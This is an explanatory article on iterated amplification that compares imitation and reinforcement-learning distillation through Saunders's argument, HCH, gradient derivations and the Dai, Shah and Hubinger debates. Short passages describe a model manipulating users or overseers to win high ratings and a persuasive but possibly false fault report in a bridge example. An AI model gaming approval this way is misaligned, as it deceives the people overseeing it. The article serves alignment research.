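# Whether reinforcement learning extends what imitation-based amplification can do

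## The two ways of training in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, without help. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in essays from 2016 onwards, and later with colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. A person, called the overseer, works on a hard question with help from copies of the current model, and the model then trains on the result. As the model improves, it gives the overseer better help, which in turn improves the training.

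The training step comes in two forms. The model can copy the helped overseer's answers, or it can earn a reward for answers that the helped overseer rates highly. William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that with no limit on computation, training by reward can achieve no more than training by copying, even though people often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Other researchers have disputed both his argument and the relevance of his conclusion to real training.

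### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, a model is trained on demonstrations, such as questions paired with a demonstrator's answers. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the demonstrator's answer. For a language model, this usually means minimising −log p(A | Q), where A is the demonstrated answer to question Q. A model that did this perfectly would answer as the demonstrator does, including any mistakes, because the training signal doesn't distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones.

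Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The model produces an answer A to a question Q, a person or an automated system gives it a numerical reward R(Q, A), and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The goal is to maximise the average reward over the answers the model itself produces. The model can therefore find answers nobody showed it, some better than any demonstration and some that merely score well. But it has to produce a good answer by chance before it can learn from it, which can take a very long time if good answers are rare. Chatbot developers commonly use both methods, first imitation and then RL on people's ratings.

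Both methods need a training signal, which is hard to get for some tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a city's transit system. People can't demonstrate excellent designs or reliably rate them, and waiting to see how the city fares takes about ten years per data point. Training on a substitute such as reported user satisfaction could lead the system to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification is meant to build a signal for tasks like this from smaller judgements that people can make.

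### One round, and two ways to finish it

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) used the example of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose the current model outputs "I don't know" when asked directly. The overseer splits the question up, first asking one copy of the model how to quantify solubility. She gets the answer that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). From these answers, she writes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

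The overseer and her copies of the model together form the amplified overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this Amp(M), where M is the model. Amp(M) answered this question better than M would, but more slowly, because it took three calls to the model and some of a person's time. The next step, distillation, trains M to do alone, in one call, what Amp(M) does or approves.

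If distillation works by imitation, M is trained on the question paired with the answer "sugar is about six times more soluble", which makes M more likely to give that answer. Iterating this process is *imitation amplification*, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification and Saunders calls Imitation-IA.

If distillation works by RL, M answers first, perhaps with "salt". The amplified overseer then answers a different question, "How good is answer X to question Y?", and her reply is the rating. She can split this question up too, and will probably ask for the same two quantities before giving "salt" a low rating. Over many attempts, M moves towards the answers she rates highest. These might include her own sentence about the factor of six, or an answer she would not have thought of, such as that sugar comes out ahead by weight but the two are nearly equal in moles, the chemist's measure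 of amount. If she rates that answer more highly, RL pushes M towards it, whereas imitation would teach it only if she had written it herself. This is *RL amplification* (Hubinger calls it approval-based amplification, and Saunders calls it RL-IA).

The reward here covers a single answer, which is unusual for RL. In most RL problems, the learner takes a long series of actions and has to work out the effect of each. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on Saunders's post why anyone would want RL for a one-step problem. Christiano replied that a model has to output its answer one word at a time, so the usual RL methods still apply, though one could equally call the problem a "contextual bandit", the standard name for choosing one action in a given situation and receiving one reward. Shah then described a version in which each action adds a word to the unfinished answer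 and every reward is zero until the last word, when the model receives the rating.

After one round, M can answer the salt question directly, and the overseer can use that ability to help answer harder questions. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate this process with multiplication. A model that can do single-digit products and multiply by ten can compute 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then repeatedly splitting those. The number of calls in such a tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Distilling at every level avoids this by reducing each branch to one call before the next level is added. However, Evans and colleagues note that no model can in general compress an exponential tree into a single call. They find some encouragement in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing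 program, which distils an enormous tree of possible moves into one network. The network plays Go imperfectly, but very well by human standards.

### HCH, the limit of perfect imitation

Suppose imitation works perfectly at every round. The first model can't provide any useful help, so the first amplified overseer is a person working alone, and the first distilled model answers exactly as that person would. In the second round, the overseer consults copies of a person working alone. In the third, each copy she consults also consults copies of a person working alone. After n rounds, the model reproduces a tree of people n levels deep.

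Christiano calls the unlimited tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". His post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in January 2016, defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. A model that imitates its amplified overseer without error satisfies M = Amp(M), and repeatedly replacing the M on the right with Amp(M) unrolls the same tree. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano adds that the sequence of rounds converges to something very like HCH only under some mild assumptions, and that no computer could compute the result in full. According to Hubinger, reaching HCH by training would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

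Readers of the HCH post asked how such a tree ever gets anything done. The tree gets nothing done if Hugh passes each question on unchanged. A commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that it works if Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller pieces of the rest, so that every branch ends in questions somebody can answer alone. Christiano conceded that if the questions don't end this way, the definition fits a whole class of HCHs, some possibly bad, and somebody has to rule those out. Another commenter asked what a limited tree could do with ten levels, if each person had one day and ten queries, which comes to roughly a billion person-days. Christiano guessed that it could go from no calculus to general relativity, and said most people were less optimistic.

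RL amplification generally has a different limit. In Hubinger's analysis, the limit is a tree with models between the people, where each model produces the output that the person above it, assisted by her own helpers, would approve of most. He notes one exception, in which the overseer first decides what she would have said and then rates the model only on how close it came. Maximising that rating amounts to imitation, so the limit is HCH again. Christiano had defined both kinds of system in the HCH post, one built on a prediction algorithm and the other, "max-HCH", on an RL algorithm. Neither can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. His intuition was that the RL version could probably match its algorithm and the prediction version probably could not, though he said he didn't know. He thus suspected that the choice of training matters before Saunders argued that it makes no difference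 in the limit.

### The 2018 experiments

The first experiments with the method used only imitation. Christiano and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on five small algorithmic tasks: applying a permutation many times, evaluating chains of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a graph, and finding which labelled group a point belongs to. A short program stood in for the human overseer. For example, to find where an item ends up after 40 rounds of the same shuffle, the program would query the model for the item's position after 20 rounds, then for where an item starting from that position ends up after 20 more.

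A second network learned to predict the overseer program's choices of subquestions and final answers, so it could generate most of the training data with little work from the program itself. Distillation was ordinary supervised learning on question–answer pairs. Early on, the model answered at random, and the only useful targets were answers to questions the overseer could settle without help. Once the model learned to answer those, slightly harder questions became answerable, and the targets kept improving ahead of the model as training continued.

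On all five tasks, the model learned nearly as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The overseer program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work without correct answers supplied from outside. It isn't evidence about how the method would work with people, since none took part and the tasks came with known decompositions. It also doesn't help in choosing between imitation and RL, because the experiments used only supervised learning. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the research, mentions this restriction as one of the simplifications.

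### Which version did Christiano mean?

Saunders opened his 2019 post by saying that he usually pictured imitation when he thought about iterated amplification. The experiments used imitation, and so did the best-known analogy for the method, from Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, picks each move after 1,600 steps of search and trains a network to predict which move the search will choose.

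Christiano replied under Saunders's post that he usually mentions RL as the intended distillation step, "except perhaps in the AGZ analogy post". His other writing mostly supports this. *Capability amplification* describes a loop of amplifying an agent, using the result to define a reward function, and training the next agent on that reward. Even in the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors expect that many important applications would train the model to maximise a learned reward.

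Shah and Christiano used the word "imitation" differently. Shah had been using it for plain copying from a dataset of questions and answers. Christiano said that he normally had in mind a less direct method, such as inferring a reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour and then running RL on it. That method uses RL, but its aim is still to reproduce the demonstrator. Imitation amplification and RL amplification therefore differ in whether the target is to match the overseer's answer or to maximise her rating, not in the training algorithm.

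### Two ambiguous phrases

Saunders stated his claim "given no computational limits" and supported it with a result about "the limit of infinite computation". These phrases can mean different things. On the finite reading, a task counts as possible if some finite amount of training computation, however large, is enough. On the infinite reading, training has reached its limit, and the model is perfect on every input at once.

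An argument that holds in the infinite limit of amplification can fail for every finite amount of computation. Suppose an overseer with unlimited space for her notes has to decide whether a given computer program ever stops. She runs the program for one step and, if it hasn't stopped, asks a helper about the rest, answering "no" if no helper replies. After n rounds of amplification, the tree of overseer and helpers is right about every program that stops within n steps and every program that never stops. But for any n, some programs stop later, and the tree gets those wrong. In the infinite limit, the tree answers correctly for every program, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do.

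"Can perform a task" also has two meanings. It can mean that a model trained with a particular overseer, given her existing habits, succeeds, or that there is some way of instructing her that would make the optimally trained model succeed. Suppose an overseer who is asked about salt and sugar follows a hunch because she never thinks of looking up the quantities. An HCH made of such people will return the hunch, however large the tree is. If she is told to ask for the two quantities first, the same tree gets the answer right. The people who wanted to build these systems mostly had the second meaning in mind. Evans and colleagues, for example, doubted that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, and expected to have to train experts to produce better ones.

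Saunders's claim is about the whole class of tasks that each version can perform, which fits the reading that allows the overseer to be instructed. If her habits are fixed, the comparison depends on both how well she answers and how well she rates answers. These can differ, because someone who answers on a hunch may still recognize a better answer.

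## The argument that reinforcement learning adds no new tasks

Saunders's argument grew out of a puzzle about Atari video games, a common test for RL. Suppose imitation amplification has produced a system that can rate each action from a given state of the game. RL can then train a player to choose the top-rated action, but once the player always does so, the improvement seems to stop. Saunders could not see how getting better at choosing actions would help with evaluating them. Ordinary RL does have such a loop, because the value of an action depends on what the player will do next. Better play therefore changes the value estimates, which in turn change the play. But if RL amplification relied only on that loop, it would just be a more complicated form of ordinary RL.

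He asked what RL amplification does that imitation amplification can't. He answered that, with no computational limits, the two perform the same class of tasks, and that RL doesn't perform them in a radically different way. He based the second claim on a comparison of the two training updates.

### The two updates

Let Y be a question, D the set of allowed answers, R(X) the amplified overseer's rating of answer X, and p(X) the probability the model in training gives to X. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest.

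The imitation update in Saunders's post has four steps:

1. Take the current model's answer to Y as the provisional best answer, X*.
2. Draw another answer X from D and ask the amplified overseer to rate it. If R(X) is higher than R(X*), let X replace X*.
3. Repeat the second step for some number of samples.
4. Adjust the model in the direction ∇p(X*), which makes X* more probable.

The RL update uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule:

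1. Draw an answer X from the model's own distribution.
2. Ask the amplified overseer for R(X).
3. Adjust the model in the direction R(X) · ∇log p(X), which makes X more probable in proportion to its rating.

In the imitation update, the overseer looks through many candidate answers and gives the best one, and the model learns to give that answer. The search is therefore part of the overseer's behaviour. REINFORCE trains on whichever answer the model samples, and compares answers only through the accumulated effect of many updates.

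Imitation-based amplification and REINFORCE both end at the best-rated answer. With enough samples from a finite D, the overseer's search almost certainly finds that answer, and training then raises its probability towards 1. For example, ten uniform draws from three answers miss any particular one less than 2% of the time, and more draws bring that chance closer to zero. REINFORCE increases the average rating, Σ p(X)R(X), which is highest when all the probability is on the best-rated answer.

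If training is perfect, imitation-based amplification can perform any task that RL-based amplification can. The overseer in the imitation version can be instructed to answer each question by searching for the answer she would rate highest, so perfect imitation of her gives the same answers as perfect RL. The helpers in the next round are then the same in both versions, so the ratings are the same, and the argument repeats for each round. RL can also reproduce imitation if it rewards matching what the overseer would have said.

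### One gradient inside the other

The updates are also closer in form than they look. REINFORCE draws X with probability p(X), so its average update is

Σ p(X) · R(X) · ∇log p(X) = Σ R(X) · ∇p(X),

where both sums run over all answers in D. The two sides are equal because ∇log p(X) is ∇p(X) divided by p(X). Now replace the ratings with a reward of 1 for the best answer and 0 for every other. Every term but one disappears, and what remains is ∇p(X*), exactly the gradient in Saunders's imitation update. His imitation is therefore REINFORCE with an all-or-nothing reward, after the overseer has done the work of finding out which answer deserves it.

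Ordinary imitation follows the gradient ∇log p(X*), which is Saunders's gradient divided by p(X*). *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) derives the same relation for language models, writing imitation as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the expert, multiplied by 1/p(X*). Dividing by p(X*) changes only the size of the step for a single question, but across many questions it gives much more weight to those where the model gives the expert's answer a low probability.

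Wu and colleagues thought this extra weight made training unstable, so they cancelled it by multiplying each word's loss by the model's probability for that word. On five sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6% after the corrected training and 18.0% after ordinary imitation. The advantage may depend a good deal on the set-up. On problems from the MATH benchmark, Wu and colleagues measured a 21-point lead for the corrected training. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead of under 4 points for the same model trained on the same dataset.

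### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with ratings 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The model initially gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so it usually gives the mediocre answer, A, and seldom the best one, B.

Language models compute a score for each option and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by their total. Training changes the scores. For REINFORCE, the average gradient on an answer's score is the answer's probability times the amount by which its rating exceeds the average rating. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula as the starting point for its proofs. The average rating here is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.57. For the imitation gradient ∇p(B), the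 entry for B is p(B)(1 − p(B)), and the entry for each other answer is minus its probability times p(B).

| Answer | Rating | Starting probability | REINFORCE gradient | Imitation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.57) = +0.021 | −0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.57) = +0.033 | 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.09 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.57) = −0.054 | −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 |

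The identity holds for these numbers. If B earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.1, and the REINFORCE formula gives 0.7 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.07 for A, 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 for B and 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.02 for C, which match the entries in the last column.

With the real ratings, the two methods at first change the model differently. Imitation immediately raises B and lowers A the most, because A holds most of the probability. REINFORCE raises both A and B, because A's rating is slightly above the model's average. A's probability at first grows almost four times as fast as B's. But B's score keeps rising while C's keeps falling, so B must eventually become as probable as C, and at that point the average rating passes A's 0.6. From then on A is worse than average and its score falls too, so only B continues to gain.

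Single updates are much noisier than the averages in the table. Seven draws in ten produce A, and each of those lowers B's score by 0.06. One draw in ten produces B and raises B's score by 0.81. Even C's score rises when the model samples it, because its rating is positive. REINFORCE finds the best answer only through the combined effect of many updates.

Another kind of training sits between the two. It freezes the model, draws many answers from it, weights each by its rating, and trains the model to imitate the weighted collection before freezing it again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that ordinary REINFORCE is the case where the frozen copy is replaced after every step. STaR, which trains a language model on its own chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, works similarly but replaces the frozen copy much less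 often. If each stage fits its collection exactly, it multiplies every answer's probability by the answer's rating and rescales the results to sum to 1. The first stage changes the probabilities in the example from 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to about 0.737, 0.158 and 0.105. The odds of B against A start at 1 to 7, and each stage multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. B therefore overtakes A at the fifth stage and has over 99% of the probability after twenty. Here repeated imitation does everything that RL does, provided that somebody supplies the ratings.

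### How people with limited time could run the search

An overseer can look through three answers, but one of Saunders's examples is a question whose answer may be any text of fewer than 100 characters, and no person could read all of those. If his argument needed an overseer with unlimited time, it would have little relevance to HCH, where each person works for perhaps an hour or a day.

Imitation-based amplification can find the best-rated answer without reinforcement learning, because people in the tree can divide the search by the answer's opening letters. Suppose every answer is exactly 100 characters long and uses only the 26 letters and the space, with spaces added to the end of short answers. Each person receives a question of the form "What is the best-rated answer to Y that begins with this text?" The first person's opening text is empty. She asks 27 helpers the same question, adding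 a different symbol to the opening text for each. Each helper returns a complete answer and its rating, and she passes on the one with the highest rating. A person whose opening text already has 100 characters asks a helper to rate that answer, then returns it with the rating.

A smaller case shows why this works. Suppose answers have two letters, each a or b, and the ratings are 0.2 for aa, 0.7 for ab, 0.5 for ba and 0.4 for bb. The helper who received "a" returns ab, rated 0.7, the helper who received "b" returns ba, rated 0.5, and the first person keeps ab. In general, if every helper returns the best answer that begins with the opening she received, the person who asked them returns the best answer that begins with her own, shorter opening. When the opening is already a complete answer, there is only one answer to return, so the claim holds there and therefore at every level above.

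If the answer is 100 characters long, each person reads at most 27 candidates, or 2,700 characters, about a page of text. The tree is 100 levels deep, not counting the people who work out the ratings, and has 27^100 leaves, or about 10^143, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Such a tree could not be built, but the argument still applies to HCH, which is by definition an unlimited tree. Limiting each person's time makes the tree deeper but doesn't change what it can find.

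Imitation amplification would build this tree one level at a time. If the model can already rate answers, the first round of training teaches it to supply the best last letter for any text of 99 characters. The next round teaches it to supply the best last two, and after 100 rounds it gives the best-rated answer in one call. The overseer makes only 27 comparisons per question in each round. Distillation must then compress 27 calls into one without making a mistake on any opening text, which is the kind of compression that Evans and colleagues doubted.

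### What has to hold

Saunders's convergence claim assumes "a perfect distillation algorithm". For REINFORCE, the closest equivalent in the mathematical literature is a softmax model with a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Mei and colleagues proved that such a model, trained with the exact average gradient and a suitable step size, approaches the highest possible average rating from any starting scores. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. The best answer's probability may fall during training, but it never approaches zero. For three answers, they also give a condition under which this probability never falls below its starting value, and the example above only just meets that condition.

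Real training uses sampled answers. Mei, Szepesvári, Schuurmans and others proved in *Small steps no more* (2025) that sampled REINFORCE still converges to the best answer with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, so unlucky samples don't permanently lock a model onto a bad answer. This is because softmax training slows down as an answer's probability nears 1, and the probability can't rise fast enough to stop the other answers from being sampled. Convergence can still take very long. In their simulations with four answers, three of ten runs at the largest learning rate were far from the best answer after a million updates.

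A language model also has to write its answer word by word, which makes writing a sequence of decisions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, states a theorem for such sequences that, with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, softmax policy gradient converges to a policy that is optimal from every state. In writing, a state is an unfinished answer. Mei and colleagues add that the theorem requires every state to have some chance of being the starting point, so training would sometimes have to begin in the middle of an answer.

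When a model can't set each answer's score independently, imitation and REINFORCE may no longer end at the same place, and neither may end at the best answer, B. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w, and its scores for A, B and C are −w, 0 and w. Whatever w is, B's score lies between the other two or equals them, so the model can never give B more than a third of the probability. With the ratings from the worked example, imitation of the best answer settles at one third each. REINFORCE settles at about 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C, which gives the highest average rating this model can reach. Larger models have far more freedom, but it isn't simple to say how much is enough. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) examined models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It found that success depends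 on which features the model has, and that the size of the approximation error doesn't reliably predict it. Perfect distillation looks like the hardest of Saunders's assumptions to meet.

The best answer, B, must also have a positive probability at the start. If p(B) were exactly zero, the model would never produce B, and both the REINFORCE gradient on its score and Saunders's ∇p(B) would be zero. In theory, softmax prevents this. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that finite scores give every permitted answer a positive probability, although many correct answers are too improbable ever to be sampled in practice. With unlimited sampling, any positive probability is enough, and a proof in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) relies on the fact that REINFORCE with bounded updates samples every answer infinitely often. A rule that discards unlikely words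 before sampling can break this condition by removing the best answer altogether.

The ratings also have to stay fixed while the model learns. If the overseer's helpers change in the middle of a round, the answer rated best may change too, and none of the convergence theorems apply. Saunders's notation avoids this by separating M1, the model that helps, from the model in training. Developers can do the same by freezing the helpers until the round ends.

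A fixed overseer may still rate the same answer inconsistently. Suppose she always rates one answer 0.9 and rates another 1.0 half the time and 0 the other half. REINFORCE responds to average ratings, so it converges to the first answer. A search that uses one rating per answer selects the second answer half the time. The two updates therefore have different targets unless the overseer rates every candidate many times and compares the averages. The extra ratings are not a problem when computation is unlimited.

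Ties do less damage, because the overseer in either version is content with any answer that shares the top rating. Mei and colleagues say that their proof extends to ties with a little extra work, whereas *Small steps no more* leaves the sampled case open and conjectures that nothing goes wrong. A tie can matter when several helpers have to agree. For example, two helpers writing parts of one calculation may each call the unknown quantity x or y, but the parts won't fit together if they choose different names. A rule such as "take the alphabetically first of the best answers" solves this, and the overseer can build it into her ratings.

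Infinite answer sets are a more serious problem. Saunders's examples include a handful of game actions and texts of limited length, but also texts of any length and probabilities, which form a continuum. The theorems of Mei and colleagues, *Small steps no more* and the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues all apply only to a finite number of answers. With texts of any length, there may be no best answer. If an overseer rates an answer of n characters at 1 − 1/n, a longer answer is always better, and both kinds of training would make answers longer forever. The search by opening letters fails too, because it has to start from the last letter and there isn't one.

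Even when a best answer exists, it may be impossible to recognise in finite time. Suppose the question asks for a proof of some mathematical statement. The overseer rates a valid proof 1, the reply "there is no proof" 0.5, and anything else 0. She can check any proof she is given. If the statement has a proof, a search through longer and longer texts eventually finds one. If it has none, "there is no proof" is the best-rated answer, but the search can never confirm this, because a valid proof might be longer than the texts examined so far. No algorithm can decide in general which statements of arithmetic have proofs. REINFORCE has the same problem, because it has seen only finitely many texts after any finite amount of training. So neither method can perform this task on the finite reading of "no computational limits". If the length of texts is limited, the set of possible answers is finite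 again and Saunders's argument applies.

Probabilities are easier. A random draw from a continuum will almost never hit the best number exactly, but if ratings change smoothly with the number, a close one earns nearly the same rating. An overseer who reads only three decimal places is choosing among 1,001 answers, from 0.000 to 1.000.

### Back to the Atari puzzle

Saunders's solution to his puzzle was that the improvement can come from better ratings of actions, rather than from the player. The question "How good is it to take this action from this state?" breaks down into further questions, some of which require searching through possible answers. RL can improve the results of these searches, and so improve the ratings.

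His example has three layers. In the first, RL trains the model to choose the action with the best rating. In the second, the model learns to produce that rating by imitating an amplified overseer, who first asks, "What is the most useful information to provide about the consequences of this action?" In the third, RL trains the answers to her question to maximise a rating of how useful they are. Suppose the player in a shooting game is considering a move to the left. Before this training, the answer might be that the left side is empty. After it, the answer might be that an enemy shot will land there in half a second. The overseer reasons as before but now gives the move a low rating, and the player learns to avoid it. Saunders also suggests a variant in which RL trains the model to give an explanation with its rating, and the overseer judges how good the explanation is.

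This fits his claim that RL adds no new tasks. An overseer in the imitation version could also have searched every possible piece of information for the most useful one, and the model could have copied what she found. The search improves the evaluation, however the model learns to do it. Saunders thought every question in the system could be treated as a request for the answer the overseer approves of most, and that the model could be trained on both her demonstrations and her ratings. The system could then learn to break problems down better than the people it started from, though he worried that many updates might take it far from anything they had demonstrated.

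For capable systems, he was most optimistic about using both updates as the situation required. Imitation might converge faster when the human data was good, and REINFORCE might converge faster when the human starting point was poor or hard to reproduce. He cited Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, an RL method that also learns from recorded human play, as a precedent.

Gan and colleagues built a recent counterpart for language models. For each mathematics question, their method collects one expert answer, three answers from a larger model and four from the model in training. It rewards all eight by the same rules and moves the model towards those that score above the group's average. On the MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 70.5%, compared with 60.7% after imitation alone and 66.0% after a standard form of RL. But with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter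 model, imitation alone reached 46.5% on the same problems and the mixed method 44.8%. The rewards came from fixed rules rather than an amplified overseer, so the experiments test combining imitation with RL but not the layered evaluation that Saunders had in mind.

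## The objection that searching for the best-rated answer is not imitation

Saunders treats searching through every allowed answer as something the overseer does, so that a model trained to copy her gives the answer her search would find. Two commenters on his post objected to this step.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, couldn't see why imitation should aim at the best-rated answer. A model that imitates the amplified overseer should give the answer she would give. If she searches only a few of the possible answers because she thinks a larger search is unsafe, she will sometimes miss the one she would have rated highest, and a faithful imitator should miss it too. Suppose she has to write to a frightened patient, and she writes three drafts and sends the best. She would surely rate some other text of that length higher, perhaps because its advice is better,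 or perhaps because it plays on her sympathies. Imitation trains the model to send her draft instead of searching for that text as RL would.

Rohin Shah thought that both of Saunders's updates were RL. He described the supposed imitation update as random search combined with gradient steps, and pointed out that replacing the overseer's rating with a reward r(X) is enough to make it work on any ordinary RL problem. In a video game, the procedure would try some actions, keep the one with the highest score and train the player towards it, without any demonstrator to imitate.

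Shah's method for imitation amplification is to ask the amplified overseer many questions, record her answers, and train the model on the question-answer pairs, without using ratings. Christiano and colleagues trained their models in much the same way in the 2018 experiments. In the earlier example with three answers, the overseer rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.9. If she writes A out of habit, Shah's dataset contains A, and a model that fits it perfectly will always answer A.

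### Whose search is it?

Saunders replied to Dai that he meant a version of imitation in which the person may do anything she wants. She may, for example, start a search over all possible answers and give the one she rates highest. This behaviour is available "by default", and designers who don't want it have to rule it out. He suspected this would be hard to do without making the system less capable. Someone would also have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

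Shah's recipe works for this overseer as well. She receives question Y, runs the search with her helpers and answers B, so the dataset contains B. Saunders's update looks like RL mainly because he put the search loop in the training program, which draws the candidates and calls on the overseer only to rate them. If she and her helpers draw the candidates instead, the model learns the same answer from plain question–answer pairs. Asking her Y without the training program distinguishes the two arrangements. If she still answers B, the search was part of her behaviour, and a model that copies her is imitating. If she answers A, the training program found B.

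Expert Iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. Its network imitates a search, but researchers usually call the whole method reinforcement learning because the search is for winning moves. Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as a close relative of Expert Iteration that has no external reward function. The rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of the searcher's judgement, whereas in iterated amplification an imitation target involves maximisation only if the overseer maximises.

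Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sided with Dai and Shah in 2020 and counted both of Saunders's updates as RL amplification. He explained in a later discussion that imitation amplification uses a formula to measure the distance between the model's answer and the overseer's, while in RL amplification a person looks at the model's answer and evaluates it. By this standard, copying an overseer who has searched is still imitation as long as nobody shows her the answers of the model being trained. Saunders's first step, which makes the current model's answer the provisional best one, violates this condition unless that answer comes from a frozen helper.

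The condition matters to Hubinger because a model can earn a high rating by influencing the person who reads its answer. For the same reason, he distrusted the exception in which RL amplification becomes imitation again because the overseer rates only how close the model's answer is to her own. She still reads the model's answer, which could change how she judges its closeness.

### A tree of people, and a tree of people and models

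Hubinger compared the two versions by asking what a model would be like if it performed perfectly on its training objective. He calls an objective outer aligned if we would be happy with such a model. Getting real training to produce that model is a separate problem, which he calls inner alignment.

Let Mₙ be the model after n rounds. Perfect training then gives:

- in imitation amplification, Mₙ₊₁(Y) = the answer to Y that the overseer gives with help from Mₙ;
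- in RL amplification, Mₙ₊₁(Y) = the answer to Y that the overseer rates highest with help from Mₙ.

Imitation-based amplification leads to HCH. In RL amplification, the overseer's helpers are themselves maximisers of an earlier overseer's rating, and that overseer's helpers were maximisers too. RL amplification therefore does not end at the answer that HCH would approve of most, because HCH's rating would come from people alone. To get that answer, designers would first have to train a model to approximate HCH and then run RL against its ratings, which Hubinger treats as a separate design.

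Suppose an overseer has to choose between two bridge designs, P and Q, and asks a helper for the most serious fault in each. In HCH, the helper is a person. He finds nothing wrong with P and a small fault in Q, so she rates P at 0.8 and Q at 0.7, and P wins. In the RL tree, the helper is a model that gives whatever fault report she would rate highest. Its report describes a dangerous vibration in P that no engineer would have thought of, so she lowers P to 0.2, and Q wins. She has avoided a bad bridge if the vibration is real, but has rejected the better design if the report is only persuasive.

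Hubinger thinks RL amplification could be more capable than HCH if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, and less capable if the models produce ideas that sound convincing but are useless. If it takes a long time to find out that an idea is bad, the RL version might look better than it is. His main objection is that a safety guarantee for the RL tree would have to cover many different models, each maximising the approval of a different subtree.

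Saunders's argument also applies to these trees. We can replace every model in the RL tree with a person instructed to try every possible answer and return the one that the person above her would rate highest. As before, she can divide the work among helpers by the answer's opening letters. The resulting tree contains only people, so it is HCH with people who follow an unusual instruction. Under the earlier assumptions of a finite set of answers, perfect training and no awkward ties, it gives exactly the same answers as the RL tree. The vibration report also appears in it, whether true or false.

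So being made of people isn't enough to make HCH safe. Hubinger's argument for HCH also assumes that designers can control what the people do, and so ensure that "all the optimization power is coming from the humans". When the people only try texts and keep the best-rated one, most of that power comes from the search. Hubinger's contrast between the two optima therefore depends on what the people are instructed to do.

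### Telling people not to search

Hubinger said as much in an online discussion of his argument. He was fairly sceptical of claims that HCH is unsafe, because it is just a group of people. His scepticism depended on those people being able to follow an instruction not to run arbitrary computer programs. A large enough tree can run any program if each person works out one step and passes on the result. Nobody in the tree needs to understand the program, and its output need not reflect what any of them wants. One commenter doubted that a group of people was so reassuring, since human society is also one and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

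Saunders answered that this instruction was the kind of detail that would put imitation amplification in a separate class, as was a similar instruction not to search all possible texts for the one that gets the most approval. He had meant his 2019 post to show that without such restrictions the two versions belong to the same class, and he expected Hubinger to agree. He also thought it could take a lot more alignment work to write restrictions that still allow a highly capable system.

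RL can also be restricted. Saunders suggested automatic checks that discard any answer outside a defined safe class. In debate, a related method in which two models argue before a human judge, the models might have to choose each move from a library of sentences people wrote in advance or quote directly from a human-written text. RL would still find the highest-rated move, but only among things people had written. He also imagined a sceptical judge who quickly rejects whatever she doesn't understand, helped by a model of her that rejects anything unlike its training examples. He admitted that he had no detailed model of this and that it might fail in some obvious way.

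Hubinger thought the ban on running programs affected the system's competitiveness (whether it can do what rival AI systems can do) but not its alignment. He saw many good reasons to doubt that HCH would be competitive. Dai objected that alignment is trivial if competitiveness doesn't count, since HCH would be perfectly safe if everyone in the tree refused to answer anything except simple arithmetic. He thought calling HCH aligned was meaningless unless one also said how much it could do.

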